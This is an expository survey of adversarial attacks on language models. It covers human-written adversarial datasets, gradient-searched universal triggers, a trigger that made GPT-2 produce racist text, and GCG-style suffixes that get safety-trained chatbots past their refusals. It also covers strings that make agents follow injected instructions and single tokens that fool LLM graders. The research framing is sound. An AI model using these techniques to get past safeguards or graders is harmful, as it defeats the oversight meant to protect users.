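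Meaningless text has little effect on the average score of a strong recent model. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put 10,000 tokens of made-up words before questions from four benchmarks. GPT-5.5's accuracy, with reasoning off, changed by at most 0.9 points on any of them. But on the worst-affected tenth of questions, accuracy fell by an average of 4.3 to 12.2 points, depending on the benchmark, while other questions became easier. These figures exclude the variation expected from repeated sampling. The affected questions differed from model to model, so an attacker couldn't rely on transfer between models, as they could with AddSent.

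The two studies seem to disagree about whether reasoning helps. Zhang and colleagues found that switching GPT-5.4 from no reasoning to a low setting sharply reduced the instability, although higher settings did not remove it. Lee and colleagues found that models reasoned longer and scored lower as distractors became more similar to the question, but a confusing distractor could cause both the longer reasoning and the errors. Zhang and colleagues changed the reasoning setting itself, so their result is better evidence that reasoning helps, at least against meaningless text. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) placed Shakespeare's plays before hard problems and found that long irrelevant text can also make models reason less.

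Irrelevant text can lower a model's score for the correct answer even when it suggests no other answer. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues studied this effect in five open models in *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026). Putting "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is" lowers the raw score of "Berlin". They traced part of the effect to certain attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. When the irrelevant sentence is present, these heads shift some of their attention to it, promote words related to it, and contribute less to the correct answer. Stopping about ten heads, roughly 1% of the total, from attending to the added text recovered an average of 57% of the lost accuracy on four tasks and largely preserved the benefit of relevant text.

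## People writing examples to fool a model

In adversarial data collection, people write the whole example against a live model, whereas Jia and Liang generated distractor sentences with automatic rules and used crowd workers only to correct them. A writer submits an example, sees the model's answer immediately and revises the example until the model gets it wrong. Other people check that the writer's label is right. Developers then retrain the model on the new examples, and writers start the next round against the improved version.

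Writers can make changes that automatic attacks can't, because software tends to spoil a text when it alters more than a few words. In *Trick Me If You Can* (2018), Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues ran a paraphrasing network on paragraph-long quiz questions, and only 3% of the paraphrases were valid. A person can change the facts or reasoning that a question depends on and still know the right answer. People can also write and revise messages to provoke offensive replies from a chatbot, but a model's failures are easier to identify when the task has a right answer.

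### Builders and breakers

*Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems* (Ettinger, Rao and colleagues, 2017) describes a 2017 contest called Build It Break It, in which people attacked language systems, though not live ones. "Builder" teams made systems that labeled sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. "Breaker" teams saw the systems' answers to 500 sentences, then took sentences from a second set of 500 and altered each one slightly to make a pair. A pair broke a system if the system labeled one sentence correctly and the other incorrectly, which suggests that the altered words caused the error. For example, a breaker might change "I love this movie!" to "I'm mad for this movie!", hoping that the system would treat "mad" as negative.

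The organizers tested six systems on pairs from four breaker teams, and each system broke on 24% to 29% of the pairs. In one pair that broke all six, the original sentence called a film a bizarre and sometimes repulsive exercise that was "a little too willing" to swoon in its own weird embrace. The breakers changed this to "just willing enough" and labeled the result positive, but all six systems still classified it as negative. Some readers might also call it negative, since it still describes the film as bizarre and sometimes repulsive. Ettinger and colleagues found several of the breakers' labels questionable and recommended that outsiders check disputed labels in future.

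### Quiz questions

In *Trick Me If You Can*, members of the Quizbowl community wrote questions to fool a model. Quizbowl is a competition in which someone reads out a paragraph of clues, from hard to easy, and players interrupt as soon as they know the answer. As the writers typed, the screen showed the model's five best guesses, the point at which it first answered correctly and the words that influenced it most. For one model, the software estimated each word's influence from the gradient, much as HotFlip estimates the effect of a replacement.

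In one example, a writer drafts a question whose answer is Johannes Brahms. The first draft says that Karl Ferdinand Pohl showed the composer some pieces on which his "Variations on a Theme by Haydn" were based. The model answers correctly almost at once. The writer notices that Pohl's name appears on Brahms's Wikipedia page and replaces it with "the archivist of the Vienna Musikverein". The model then guesses Chopin. When the next sentence mentions the "Variations" by name, the model answers Brahms again, so the writer gives the title in German.

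115 people wrote 1,213 questions, 807 of them against a search system that matched words and 406 against a recurrent network. The questions written against the search system also lowered the accuracy of a third model, which nobody had targeted, from 54.1% to 32.4%. The new questions were no harder for experienced players, who answered 89.7% of a sample of 60 correctly, compared with 84.2% of 60 ordinary questions, and interrupted earlier. A leading quiz system that had beaten a team of experts 475–200 on ordinary questions lost 300–30 to a comparable team on the new ones.

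Many of the questions required the model to connect facts. One clue was that a building dedicated to this man was the site of the "I Have a Dream" speech. The model answered Martin Luther King Jr., but the building is the Lincoln Memorial, so the correct answer was Abraham Lincoln. The most common trick was to paraphrase a familiar clue, which appeared in 38% of a sample of questions.

### Three rounds of entailment

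Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, retrained the model between rounds of writing. NLI stands for natural language inference, another name for the entailment task. Writers received a passage and a target label, and had to write a statement that followed from the passage, contradicted it or did neither, depending on the label. After each attempt, they saw the probability the model gave to each label. They had up to 5 attempts per passage in the first round and 10 in later rounds. When the model chose the wrong label, two other workers checked the writer's label, and a third settled any disagreement.

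| Round | Models attacked | Passages | Examples | Confirmed errors | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | Wikipedia | 18,946 | 18.33% | 3.4 |
| 2 | Several copies of RoBERTa | Wikipedia | 47,460 | 8.07% | 6.4 |
| 3 | Several copies of RoBERTa, with more training | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech and others | 102,859 | 8.60% | 6.4 |

The model improved from round to round. The error rate rose slightly in the third round because the passages were more varied, but on Wikipedia passages alone it fell to 6.92%. The training data also included examples that the model had labeled correctly, while the test sets contained only confirmed model errors.

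Over the three rounds, the model disagreed with the writer 18.54% of the time, but the checkers confirmed an error in only 9.52% of all cases, so about half of the apparent successes didn't count. Most automatic synonym attacks had no such check, which is one reason their success rates were too high.

One item from the first round shows what writers exploited. The passage describes Kota Ramakrishna Karanth as an Indian lawyer and politician, and the elder brother of a noted novelist. Given the target label "neither", the writer submitted the statement that Karanth "has a brother who was a novelist and a politician". The passage does not indicate whether the brother was also a politician. The model answered that the statement followed from the passage, as one would expect if it matched words without tracking whom they described. One of the first two checkers made the same mistake, and the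 third agreed with the writer.

Other labels are open to dispute. One passage says a man gave all the information he felt comfortable sharing, and the writer's statement says he gave "some" of it. The writer and both checkers called this a contradiction, because "some" usually implies "not all". The model answered that the statement follows, which is defensible because, in strict logic, someone who gave all of it also gave some of it. Another statement says the film *Toolbox Murders* is both 41 and 15 years old. This follows from the release dates of the original (1978) and the remake (2004), but only if the year is 2019. But a linguist who reviewed 500 test items from each round judged only 3% to 4% ambiguous or debatable.

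The best RoBERTa model, trained on all three rounds and several older datasets, scored 73.8%, 48.9% and 44.4% on the three test sets, where guessing would score about 33%. It scored over 90% on the older tests. A version given the statements without the passages scored 49.7%, 46.3% and 42.8%, so including the passages added less than three percentage points in each of the last two rounds. Nie and colleagues considered whether bad training data might be to blame, but found that training on the adversarial examples alone gave about 86% accuracy on an older test. They concluded that the new tests were very hard.

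### Reading questions written against three models

In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) ran the same writing task against three increasingly strong models: BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa. Writers asked questions about SQuAD's Wikipedia passages and marked the right answers. A model's answer counted as correct if its F1 score against the writer's was above 40%. Writers fooled BiDAF on 59.4% of attempts, BERT on 47.1% and RoBERTa on 44.0%. The researchers collected 12,000 successful questions per model, for about $27,000 in total.

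They then trained new copies of RoBERTa on 10,000 questions from each source. The table shows F1 scores.

| Training questions | SQuAD test | Written against BiDAF | Written against BERT | Written against RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SQuAD | 82.8 | 53.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 |
| Written against BiDAF | 80.0 | 64.3 | 51.5 | 39.9 |
| Written against BERT | 75.1 | 60.7 | 49.8 | 38.8 |
| Written against RoBERTa | 72.1 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 41.0 |

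Training RoBERTa on questions written against BiDAF, a 2016 recurrent model, prepared it for the hardest test almost as well as training it on questions written against RoBERTa itself. Adversarial data can therefore remain useful for training after the model it targeted has become obsolete. It loses its value as a test sooner. After training on all the questions together, RoBERTa scored 74.1 on the test written against BiDAF, close to the human score of 78.5.

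The first column shows that RoBERTa did worse on ordinary SQuAD questions when it was trained on questions written to beat a stronger model. Adding all of SQuAD to the training data eliminated this loss. BiDAF learned little from any of the adversarial questions, including those written to beat it, so the method also depends on having a capable model to train.

### Dynabench

Facebook's research group built Dynabench, a website where anyone could try to fool a current model and other people would verify the failures. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) argued in *Dynabench* that fixed tests stopped being useful too quickly. Models had reached the human score on GLUE, a well-known collection of language tests, about a year after its release. Dynabench was instead meant to run permanently, with a new round whenever the models improved.

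| Task | Confirmed errors | Examples | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 43.9% | 41,255 | 4 |
| Sentiment | 35.0% | 19,975 | 3 |
| Questions about a passage | 33.7% | 36,406 | 2 |
| Entailment | 33.2% | 170,294 | 4 |

These rates are hard to interpret. Nearly all of the entailment examples came from Adversarial NLI, which reported a rate of 9.52%, so the two papers apparently counted errors differently. Kiela and colleagues also warn against comparing rates across tasks, because the models and writing tools differed.

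In the sentiment project, writers produced more varied sentences when they edited a real review than when they invented one. The hate speech project hired and trained analysts instead of using crowd workers. In later rounds, it asked them to alter about half of the entries just enough to reverse the label. After four rounds, the model scored 94% on HateCheck, a separate set of diagnostic tests.

Kiela and colleagues took the results on Adversarial NLI as evidence that models were still far from human ability. In 2020, GPT-3 scored barely above chance on it when given only a few examples in its prompt. Scores from that period don't show how well current models would do.

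Facebook's researchers and their collaborators continued to expand the platform. *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) added a service that ran submitted models itself, so developers no longer reported their own scores. It also measured the models' speed, memory use and robustness. *Dynatask* (2022) added a software library that let other researchers set up their own tasks.

### Examples tied to one model

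Critics of adversarial data collection worried that writers would find one model's quirks instead of general weaknesses. Some evidence supports this. After two rounds of Adversarial NLI, BERT was weaker than RoBERTa on the older tests. But on the third round's test, which people wrote to fool RoBERTa, BERT scored 33.4% and RoBERTa 20.4%, well below chance. In the quiz study, the questions written against the recurrent network barely affected the search system.

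Whether a question fools a model can depend on random choices made in training. Bartolo and colleagues retrained BERT on the same data with a different random starting point. The test included only questions written against the original copy that it had got wrong, but the new copy answered 18.9% of them exactly right, so some had fooled the original by chance. Chance doesn't explain most of the failures, though, since BERT answered over 80% of ordinary SQuAD questions exactly right.

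Writers find it harder to exploit one model's quirks when they face several models. In their second and third rounds, Nie and colleagues picked one of several copies of RoBERTa at random for each attempt. RoBERTa still scored below chance on the resulting examples, so the writers had found weaknesses that its copies shared. Dynabench's fourth entailment round combined two different kinds of model.

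### A distorted picture of ordinary use

In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) objected to using adversarial examples as tests. They agreed that the standard tests had become too easy, but argued that collecting examples that current models fail guarantees low scores and obscures the abilities a test should measure.

Suppose one model fails on 20% of ordinary questions and another on 2%. If writers build a test for each model from its own failures, each scores zero on its own test, although the first fails ten times as often on ordinary questions. A third model's score on either test depends partly on how closely it resembles the model that the writers attacked. Adversarial tests are therefore a poor way to rank models or to estimate how often users will meet an error. Bowman and Dahl thought that larger, better-designed datasets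 with more reliable labels and better handling of social bias would do more to repair the standard tests.

Kiela and colleagues accepted that adversarial collection could produce unnatural text, but argued that the worst case is more interesting than average performance when people depend on a system. They also recommended testing models on all earlier rounds and any good ordinary tests, as well as the newest round. Using both adversarial and ordinary tests lets developers measure how often a model fails in ordinary use and see what its failures look like.

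### A randomized comparison

Earlier studies could not cleanly show whether adversarial examples make good training data, because their writers, passages and instructions differed. To test this, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, randomly assigned crowd workers to one of three groups. One group tried to fool BERT, another a similar model called ELECTRA, and the third wrote ordinary questions with no model present. All three saw the same 10,000 passages and received the same basic pay, with a bonus for each question that fooled a model. Each group wrote about 50,000 questions. The study took seven months and cost about $50,000.

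For the comparison with BERT, the researchers made three training sets of about 11,300 questions each. The first contained only questions that had fooled BERT. The second was a random sample of all the questions by the same writers, including those that had failed to fool BERT, and the third contained ordinary questions. For each passage, the three sets had the same number of questions. The table shows how often RoBERTa's answers exactly matched the right ones after each kind of training.

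| Test | Trained on questions that fooled BERT | Trained on all attempts to fool BERT | Trained on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the AI (written against RoBERTa) | 21.9% | 21.3% | 12.8% |
| DROP | 34.1% | 38.1% | 24.4% |
| SQuAD | 60.0% | 65.4% | 66.4% |
| NewsQA | 33.8% | 39.5% | 44.0% |
| TriviaQA | 37.0% | 43.3% | 47.0% |

Training on adversarial data raised scores on the first two tests, which people had written to fool a model, but lowered them on the other three. BERT showed the same pattern. On 9 of 12 outside datasets, it did significantly better after training on ordinary questions than after training on adversarial ones, and on 6 of them the difference was more than 10 percentage points.

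Training only on the questions that fooled the model worsened results on most tests, perhaps partly because writers avoided the kinds of questions it answered well. In one sample, 148 questions from ordinary writers began with "when", compared with only 50 of those that fooled BERT. The training data therefore included few questions about dates, which are common in normal use.

Kaushik and colleagues' findings look less favorable than those of Bartolo and colleagues, but the two studies partly agree. In Bartolo and colleagues' *Beat the AI*, BERT did slightly better on real search-engine questions after training on questions written against BiDAF than after training on SQuAD (69.8 versus 68.2 F1). It did worse after training on questions written against the stronger models BERT (65.7) and RoBERTa (62.4). Kaushik and colleagues used only strong models as opponents and also found losses. In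 their randomized study, mixing in 23,100 existing questions narrowed the gap between training on adversarial questions and training on ordinary ones, though adding ordinary questions often still gave better results.

### Twenty rounds instead of one

The randomized study covered a single round of writing. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) suspected that the benefits would take longer to appear, because writers don't need new kinds of example until a model has learned from the old ones. To make many rounds practical, they used just ten passages and asked only whether a statement followed from one of them. They ran 20 rounds of about a day each, with 550 new statements per round. One group of writers faced a model retrained after every round, another faced a model that never changed, and a third had no model.

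The researchers and five other specialists wrote a separate test of about 1,000 statements on the same passages, without using a model. For the first four rounds, the models trained on ordinary examples were the most accurate. After that, more ordinary examples helped little, while adversarial examples kept raising accuracy. After 20 rounds, the model trained on examples written against the regularly updated opponent scored 84.4%. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary examples, which implies that the latter scored about 79%. People scored 93.2%.

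The adversarial statements were longer and more varied, and a model could less often predict their labels without the passage. They cost about twice as much each, but Wallace and colleagues still considered them better value because adding more ordinary examples had brought so little improvement. The data also helped ALBERT, a newer model that the writers had not attacked. It scored 85.8% after training on the adversarial examples and 83.1% after training on the ordinary ones, a smaller advantage than RoBERTa's.

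The result counters one of the criticisms, since the specialists had not written their test to fool a model. But the test used the same ten passages as the training data, so it showed only that twenty rounds had made the model better at judging new statements about familiar passages. On two outside entailment tests, the models from all three groups scored about the same as the model that had seen none of the new examples.

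## Universal triggers: one phrase that works on any input

A universal trigger is a fixed sequence of tokens that causes a chosen failure when added to almost any input. Quiz writers, synonym attacks and HotFlip had to start again with each new text. An attacker searches for a universal trigger once, on a model whose gradients they can calculate, and can then publish it for others to paste in front of a film review or into a web page. Spammers had already used a crude version of this idea when they padded their messages with innocent words. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) turned it into a general method and tested it on sentiment classifiers, entailment models, reading-comprehension models and GPT-2.

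### Objective and search

For a chosen wrong output ỹ, the attacker looks for the trigger t with the lowest expected loss over a whole dataset D:

t* = arg minₜ E₍ₓ∼D₎ [ L(ỹ, f(t; x)) ]

Here f(t; x) is the model's output when the trigger t comes before the text x, and L measures how far that output is from ỹ. This search lowers the loss for a wrong answer on all texts together, whereas HotFlip raised the loss for the right answer on one text.

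The search for a three-word trigger starts with the filler "the the the". The attacker puts it in front of a batch of texts, calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to each trigger word's embedding, and averages the gradients over the batch. The attacker then uses this average in HotFlip's linear estimate to rank every word in the vocabulary as a replacement. This table shows invented estimates of how much the loss changes when the attacker replaces the first "the" to get two favorable reviews labeled "negative".

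| Replacement | Review A | Review B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| window | −1.5 | 0.9 | −0.3 |
| tapping | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.4 |
| zoning | −0.8 | −0.6 | −0.7 |

An attacker who cared only about review A would choose "window", but that word would make review B harder to flip. "Zoning" has the best average.

Because the estimates are rough, the attacker runs the model on the highest-ranked candidates (20 per position for sentiment, 100 for GPT-2) and measures the actual loss on the batch. The attacker works through the positions from left to right, using beam search to keep the best few partial triggers, and repeats the process with new batches until the trigger stops improving. Keeping several partial triggers instead of one helped a lot against reading-comprehension models but hardly at all against classifiers.

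### Film reviews

Wallace and colleagues barred a list of sentiment words from the trigger, since putting "amazing" in front of a hostile review would be a trivial solution. The search returned "zoning tapping fiennes". Adding those three words to the front of positive reviews cut a recurrent network's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. On negative reviews, "comedy comedy blutarsky" cut its accuracy from 86.6% to 23.6%. Longer triggers lowered accuracy further, from 46% with one word to 13% with ten on positive reviews.

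*Universal Adversarial Triggers* (Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a student project, repeated the sentiment attack and compared its gradient search with simpler searches. The gradient search cut accuracy on positive reviews from 91.0% to 8.6%. Sampling words at random and keeping the most damaging ones cut it to 11.3%. The gap was wider on negative reviews, where accuracy fell to 9.3% with the gradient search and 20.3% with random sampling. But the students' triggers included phrases such as "sucks lifeless lifeless", which the 2019 rules would have excluded. Random sampling is more likely to find an effective trigger when openly hostile words are allowed, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much the gradient helped find the 2019 trigger "zoning tapping fiennes".

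The students also put a classifier through 100 rounds of attack and retraining on the triggers found against it. Its accuracy rose from 3.0% to 48.8% on attacked reviews and from 82.5% to 83.9% on clean ones.

### One word against entailment models

On SNLI, adding a single word before the second sentence could make a model misclassify the pair. Wallace and colleagues searched for these words using the averaged gradients of two models. They left a third model, which used a newer kind of embedding called ELMo, out of the search. For each correct label, the table shows the first-listed trigger and the accuracy of the third model and one of the two models used in the search.

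| Correct label | Trigger | Attacked model, before and after | Third model, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | nobody | 89.49% → 0.03% | 90.88% → 0.50% |
| Neither | nobody | 84.62% → 0.53% | 83.04% → 13.61% |
| Contradiction | joyously | 86.31% → 73.31% | 85.17% → 60.67% |

The success of "nobody" comes from a habit in the data. Crowd workers wrote SNLI's second sentences, and some words appear much more often in sentences with one label than in others. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures this:

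PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) · p(label)) ]

If a third of all sentences are contradictions but 90% of sentences containing a certain word are, the ratio is 2.7 and the PMI is about 1. A word with no connection to the label has a PMI of 0. "Nobody" had the highest PMI with contradiction of any word in SNLI. A model trained on this data can score well by treating "nobody" as a sign of contradiction, regardless of the first sentence.

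Wallace and colleagues tested this explanation by picking words with high PMI, without using a gradient search. Adding "no" reduced one model's accuracy on entailment examples to 2.26%, and "tv" reduced it to 1.45%. They suspected that contradictions were harder to flip because the models tended to predict entailment when the two sentences shared many words. A trigger that is the same for every example can't create that overlap.

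Some of these errors are debatable, because "nobody" in front of "a man is sleeping" could be read as a clumsy denial. The same problem arises in fact-checking, where a model decides whether evidence supports a claim. In tests described in *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025), 8 of the 18 best triggers were negations such as "nothing" and "nowhere". When the search also had to preserve the claim's meaning, the triggers became less effective. Negation can't explain all of the SNLI results, though, because "championship" isn't a negation and it reduced accuracy on entailment examples to below 1%.

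### Forcing an answer

For SQuAD, the attacker chose an answer in advance, searched for words to put around it, and placed the resulting trigger at the start of the paragraph. An attack succeeded only if the model's answer matched the chosen one exactly. The chosen answers were "donald trump" for "who" questions, "january 2014" for "when", "new york" for "where", and a phrase about killing Americans for "why". The target was BiDAF, one of the models that Jia and Liang had fooled with distractor sentences.

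| Question type | Questions | Chosen answer alone | Full trigger | Full trigger on an ELMo-based model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 155 | 0.6% | 31.6% | 49.7% |
| Who | 1,109 | 13.8% | 48.3% | 4.2% |
| When | 713 | 28.6% | 44.0% | 31.4% |
| Where | 478 | 16.9% | 46.7% | 5.9% |

The paper's abstract gives a higher figure for "why" questions, 72%, which comes from using a shortened trigger on the ELMo-based model. Wallace and colleagues removed tokens from the original trigger while querying that model, and kept the version that worked best. The result shows that the original trigger contained tokens useful only against BiDAF, but an attacker without access to the ELMo-based model could not have made the same selection.

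The words around the answer mattered more than the answer itself. When the researchers replaced "new york" with "los angeles" without changing the rest of the trigger, the success rate rose from at most 46.7% to 49.2%. When they cut every question down to its question word, such as "who?", the triggers succeeded on 100% of "who", "when" and "where" questions and 96% of "why" questions. BiDAF had evidently learned to look for the type of text that the question word called for, and the other words in the question were its main protection against the triggers.

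Word associations explain less here than on SNLI. "Because" has the highest PMI of any word that comes just before the answer to a "why" question, and it appears in the "why" trigger. But triggers assembled at random from high-PMI words did only slightly better than the chosen answer alone, and for "why" questions even the best of 20 such triggers never succeeded. Word order also mattered, since shuffling the words around the answer cut the "why" trigger's average success rate from 31.6% to 1.7%, though the "who" trigger's rate fell by only about 7 percentage points.

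### Racist text from GPT-2

Wallace and colleagues attacked GPT-2 by targeting a kind of content, because a generative model has no single wrong answer to target. They wrote thirty racist statements and searched for six tokens that made the smallest version of GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, likely to produce them. The tokens they found were near-gibberish ending in a word for Black people.

They then generated 100 continuations of the trigger and labeled them by hand. Of these, 63% contained an explicitly racist statement, compared with 2% when the prompt was only the trigger's last word, the one part with an obvious connection to race. The trigger also worked on the 345-million-parameter version, where 58% of continuations were explicitly racist and the text was more fluent. Replacing the last word with the name of another group still produced abuse.

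In the paper's appendix, the shares for the four labels on the smaller model add up to 110%, so at least one of them is wrong. All 200 continuations followed the trigger alone, with no user text in between. The paper prints examples in which GPT-2 turned a user's harmless opening into abuse, but it doesn't measure how often that happened. The experiment therefore shows that the trigger reliably produced racist text on its own, but gives only anecdotal evidence that it did so for any input. GPT-2 could also produce toxic text from ordinary prompts, so an optimized trigger wasn't necessary.

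Unlike "nobody", this trigger doesn't point to a recognizable pattern in the training data, and Wallace and colleagues called it nonsensical. Heidenreich and Williams (2021), in *The Earth Is Flat and the Sun Is Not a Star*, studied more triggers for GPT-2. They warned that attackers without access to a language model's internals could influence it even after it was in use, and called for immediate safeguards.

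### Triggers that sound natural

The trigger "zoning tapping fiennes" is easy to spot. Its words appear an average of 14 times in the training reviews, compared with 6,700 for the words in ordinary reviews. A language model can also flag such a phrase, because each word is very unlikely to follow the one before. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) looked for triggers that would pass these checks.

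Song and colleagues used a generator, a network trained on ordinary English that turns a list of random numbers into a phrase. The attacker can change these numbers by small amounts, as with pixels, and moves them in the direction that raises the classifier's loss. Limiting how far the numbers can move from their starting values keeps the phrases reasonably fluent. They ran the search from 256 starting points and ranked the resulting phrases by how much they hurt the classifier's performance and by the probability GPT-2 assigned them. The table shows classifier accuracy with eight-word triggers.

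| Texts | No trigger | 2019 method | Natural triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 89.00% | 15.51% | 26.95% |
| Negative reviews | 82.57% | 2.85% | 8.55% |
| Entailment | 89.76% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Neither | 86.52% | 0.00% | 3.26% |
| Contradiction | 79.83% | 23.02% | 26.78% |

The natural triggers were nearly as damaging as those from the 2019 method. When crowd workers compared a trigger of each kind, 78% of their judgments favored the new one as more natural. When workers judged complete texts one at a time, they called 44% of those with the new triggers natural, compared with 23% for the 2019 method and 83% for unaltered text. On SNLI, the natural triggers would have passed a filter based on GPT-2's scores, because GPT-2 assigned them higher probability than the dataset's own sentences.

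Fluent triggers made the results harder to interpret, however, because, unlike gibberish, they add a claim to the input. The trigger for positive reviews, "the accident forced the empty windows shut down", contains none of the banned sentiment words but still describes something bad. The entailment trigger describes women taking a photo last month. Putting it in front of a sentence adds a claim that the first sentence of the pair usually doesn't support, so "entailment" is often no longer the right label, and part of the fall to 0% accuracy comes from the model answering correctly.

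### AutoPrompt

Trigger search can also find words that help a model give the right answer. In *AutoPrompt* (2020), Shin, Razeghi, Wallace and colleagues used a version of it to find out what BERT and RoBERTa had learned before any task-specific training. Both models had learned to fill in missing words, so the team turned each task into a sentence with a blank. They then added a few trigger tokens, the same ones for every input, chosen to raise the probability of the right label.

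The best prompt for sentiment with RoBERTa placed "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" between the review and the blank. Each label had its own set of words, which the method also chose automatically, and the probability of a label was the sum of the probabilities of its words in the blank:

p(label | prompt) = Σ p(blank = w | prompt), summed over the label's words w

If "marvelous" has a probability of 0.04 and another positive word has 0.02, the positive label scores 0.06 and is chosen if the probabilities of the negative words add up to less.

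RoBERTa labeled 91.4% of film-review sentences correctly with this prompt, compared with 85.2% with "this movie was" before the blank. BERT improved from 63.2% to 82.3%. Versions fully trained for the task still did better, at 96.7% for RoBERTa and 93.5% for BERT. The method also drew out more facts, such as where a person was born. The right word came first 43.3% of the time, compared with 34.1% for the best earlier single prompts. Shin and colleagues concluded that tests with hand-written prompts underestimate what a model has learned. They found their own prompts by searching over labeled examples, however, so some of the improvement may come from those examples.

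Later models responded well to plain instructions, which made this use of the search largely obsolete. It was still unclear why nonsense should work better than English. *Unnatural language processing* (2023) found that models process such prompts differently from prompts written by people at every stage, as though they had developed a separate pathway for them. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (Melamed, McCabe and Huang, 2025) found that the prompts consist mainly of punctuation and rare nouns, and that a small part of a model's internal activity is enough to distinguish them from natural text.

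In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) found more order in optimized prompts. They optimized ten-token prompts to make a model produce a given sentence, then removed and replaced tokens one at a time. In 73% of the prompts, at least one token could be removed without changing the output. Of the remaining tokens, some were filler that hundreds of unrelated tokens could replace, and others were keywords loosely connected to the output, so "Irish" could replace "Ireland". The last token was nearly always essential and usually led naturally into the sentence that followed. Ordinary English prompts showed some of the same patterns.

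This explanation partly fits the GPT-2 trigger, whose last word names a group of people and sets the subject of what follows. But it doesn't cover what the earlier tokens contribute, and they account for the difference between 2% and 63%.

### Transfer to safety-trained models

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) adapted the trigger search to safety-trained chatbots. It optimized suffixes that led the chatbots to answer requests they would normally refuse. The paper claimed that one suffix works on many requests and that it transfers to other models, but later evidence supports the first claim better than the second.

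Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the 2023 search and tried the suffixes on 13 open models. They reproduced the reported transfer to GPT-3.5-Turbo but saw little transfer to GPT-4. Results on the open models depended heavily on the kind of safety training. Some models had been trained on comparisons between better and worse answers, often from human feedback. Suffixes optimized on other models had almost no effect on these, and for three of them, including Llama2-7B-Chat, the average increase in harmful answers was zero. Even suffixes optimized directly on Llama2-13B-Chat raised its rate of harmful answers by only 4 percentage points. Models trained only to imitate examples of good answers were much easier to attack, although they refused many harmful requests without a suffix. On those models, a suffix that worked on the requests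 used in the search usually worked on new ones too.

*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025), by contrast, calls transfer well established. The disagreement is partly about what transfer means, because that paper counts success on new requests to the same model as well as on new models.

A trigger may not work on every input, even for the model it was optimized on. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), researchers optimized a suffix on 25 harmful requests for each of three models. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average harmfulness score was about 0.28, both on those requests and on new ones. Two Qwen models agreed to help but wrote about something else, such as fitness tips. A test that only looked for an agreeable opening would have counted those answers as successes. *The Resurgence of GCG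 Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) showed how much such tests can overstate success. On a very small Qwen model, the success rate was 93.3% when measured by matching phrases, but 62.6% when GPT-4o judged whether the answers were harmful. Judged by GPT-4o, attacks on a much larger model, GPT-OSS-20B, succeeded 4.0% of the time.

*AnchorRep* (2026) attributes universality to insufficient safety training, citing suffixes made for one request that worked less than 1% of the time on other requests to Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-7B. Vicuna fits this explanation poorly because it learned by imitation, and Meade and colleagues found such models easy to attack. They optimized each suffix on 25 requests instead of one, which may explain the difference.

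The family a model belongs to also matters. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, optimized strings on a small Qwen model to make AI agents follow instructions hidden in the material they were reading. The strings succeeded 22% to 36% of the time on larger Qwen models and less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the more general of two kinds of string succeeded 7.7% of the time. The researchers counted only cases where the attack had worked on the original model, so these rates, if anything, overstate how well it transfers. But they used only one source model, and optimizing on several at once might produce strings that transfer better.

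Universal triggers made of ordinary text have transferred better between models, as did the savings advice that Rajeev and colleagues added to math problems. Even simpler triggers can work on models that developers use to grade other models' answers. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4o, when used as a grader, accepted an "answer" containing only punctuation, such as a colon, up to 35% of the time. Grading models that the researchers had trained to resist this trick almost never accepted such answers.

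## Toxic text from ordinary prompts

A language model trained only to continue web text can produce abuse without being attacked. Training raises the probability of whatever people wrote next, and it treats insults the same as any other text. Given the opening "So, I'm starting to think she's full", GPT-2 and similar models sometimes continued with a harmless phrase and sometimes with a vulgar idiom. These models pick each token partly at random, favoring the likelier ones, so even a fairly unlikely insult will turn up if someone requests enough continuations.

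*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) took about 100,000 sentence openings from real web pages and tested how often models continued them with toxic text. The openings had not been optimized to produce toxic text, unlike the trigger Wallace and colleagues had used a year earlier to draw racist text from GPT-2.

### How the benchmark works

The sentences came from OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data made up of about 8 million documents linked from Reddit. Gehman and colleagues scored the sentences with Perspective, a free toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit that was trained on comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites. Perspective scores each text from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make people leave a discussion. A text that scores 0.9 is more likely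 to be toxic than one that scores 0.6, but not necessarily nastier. The researchers counted a text as toxic if it scored 0.5 or higher.

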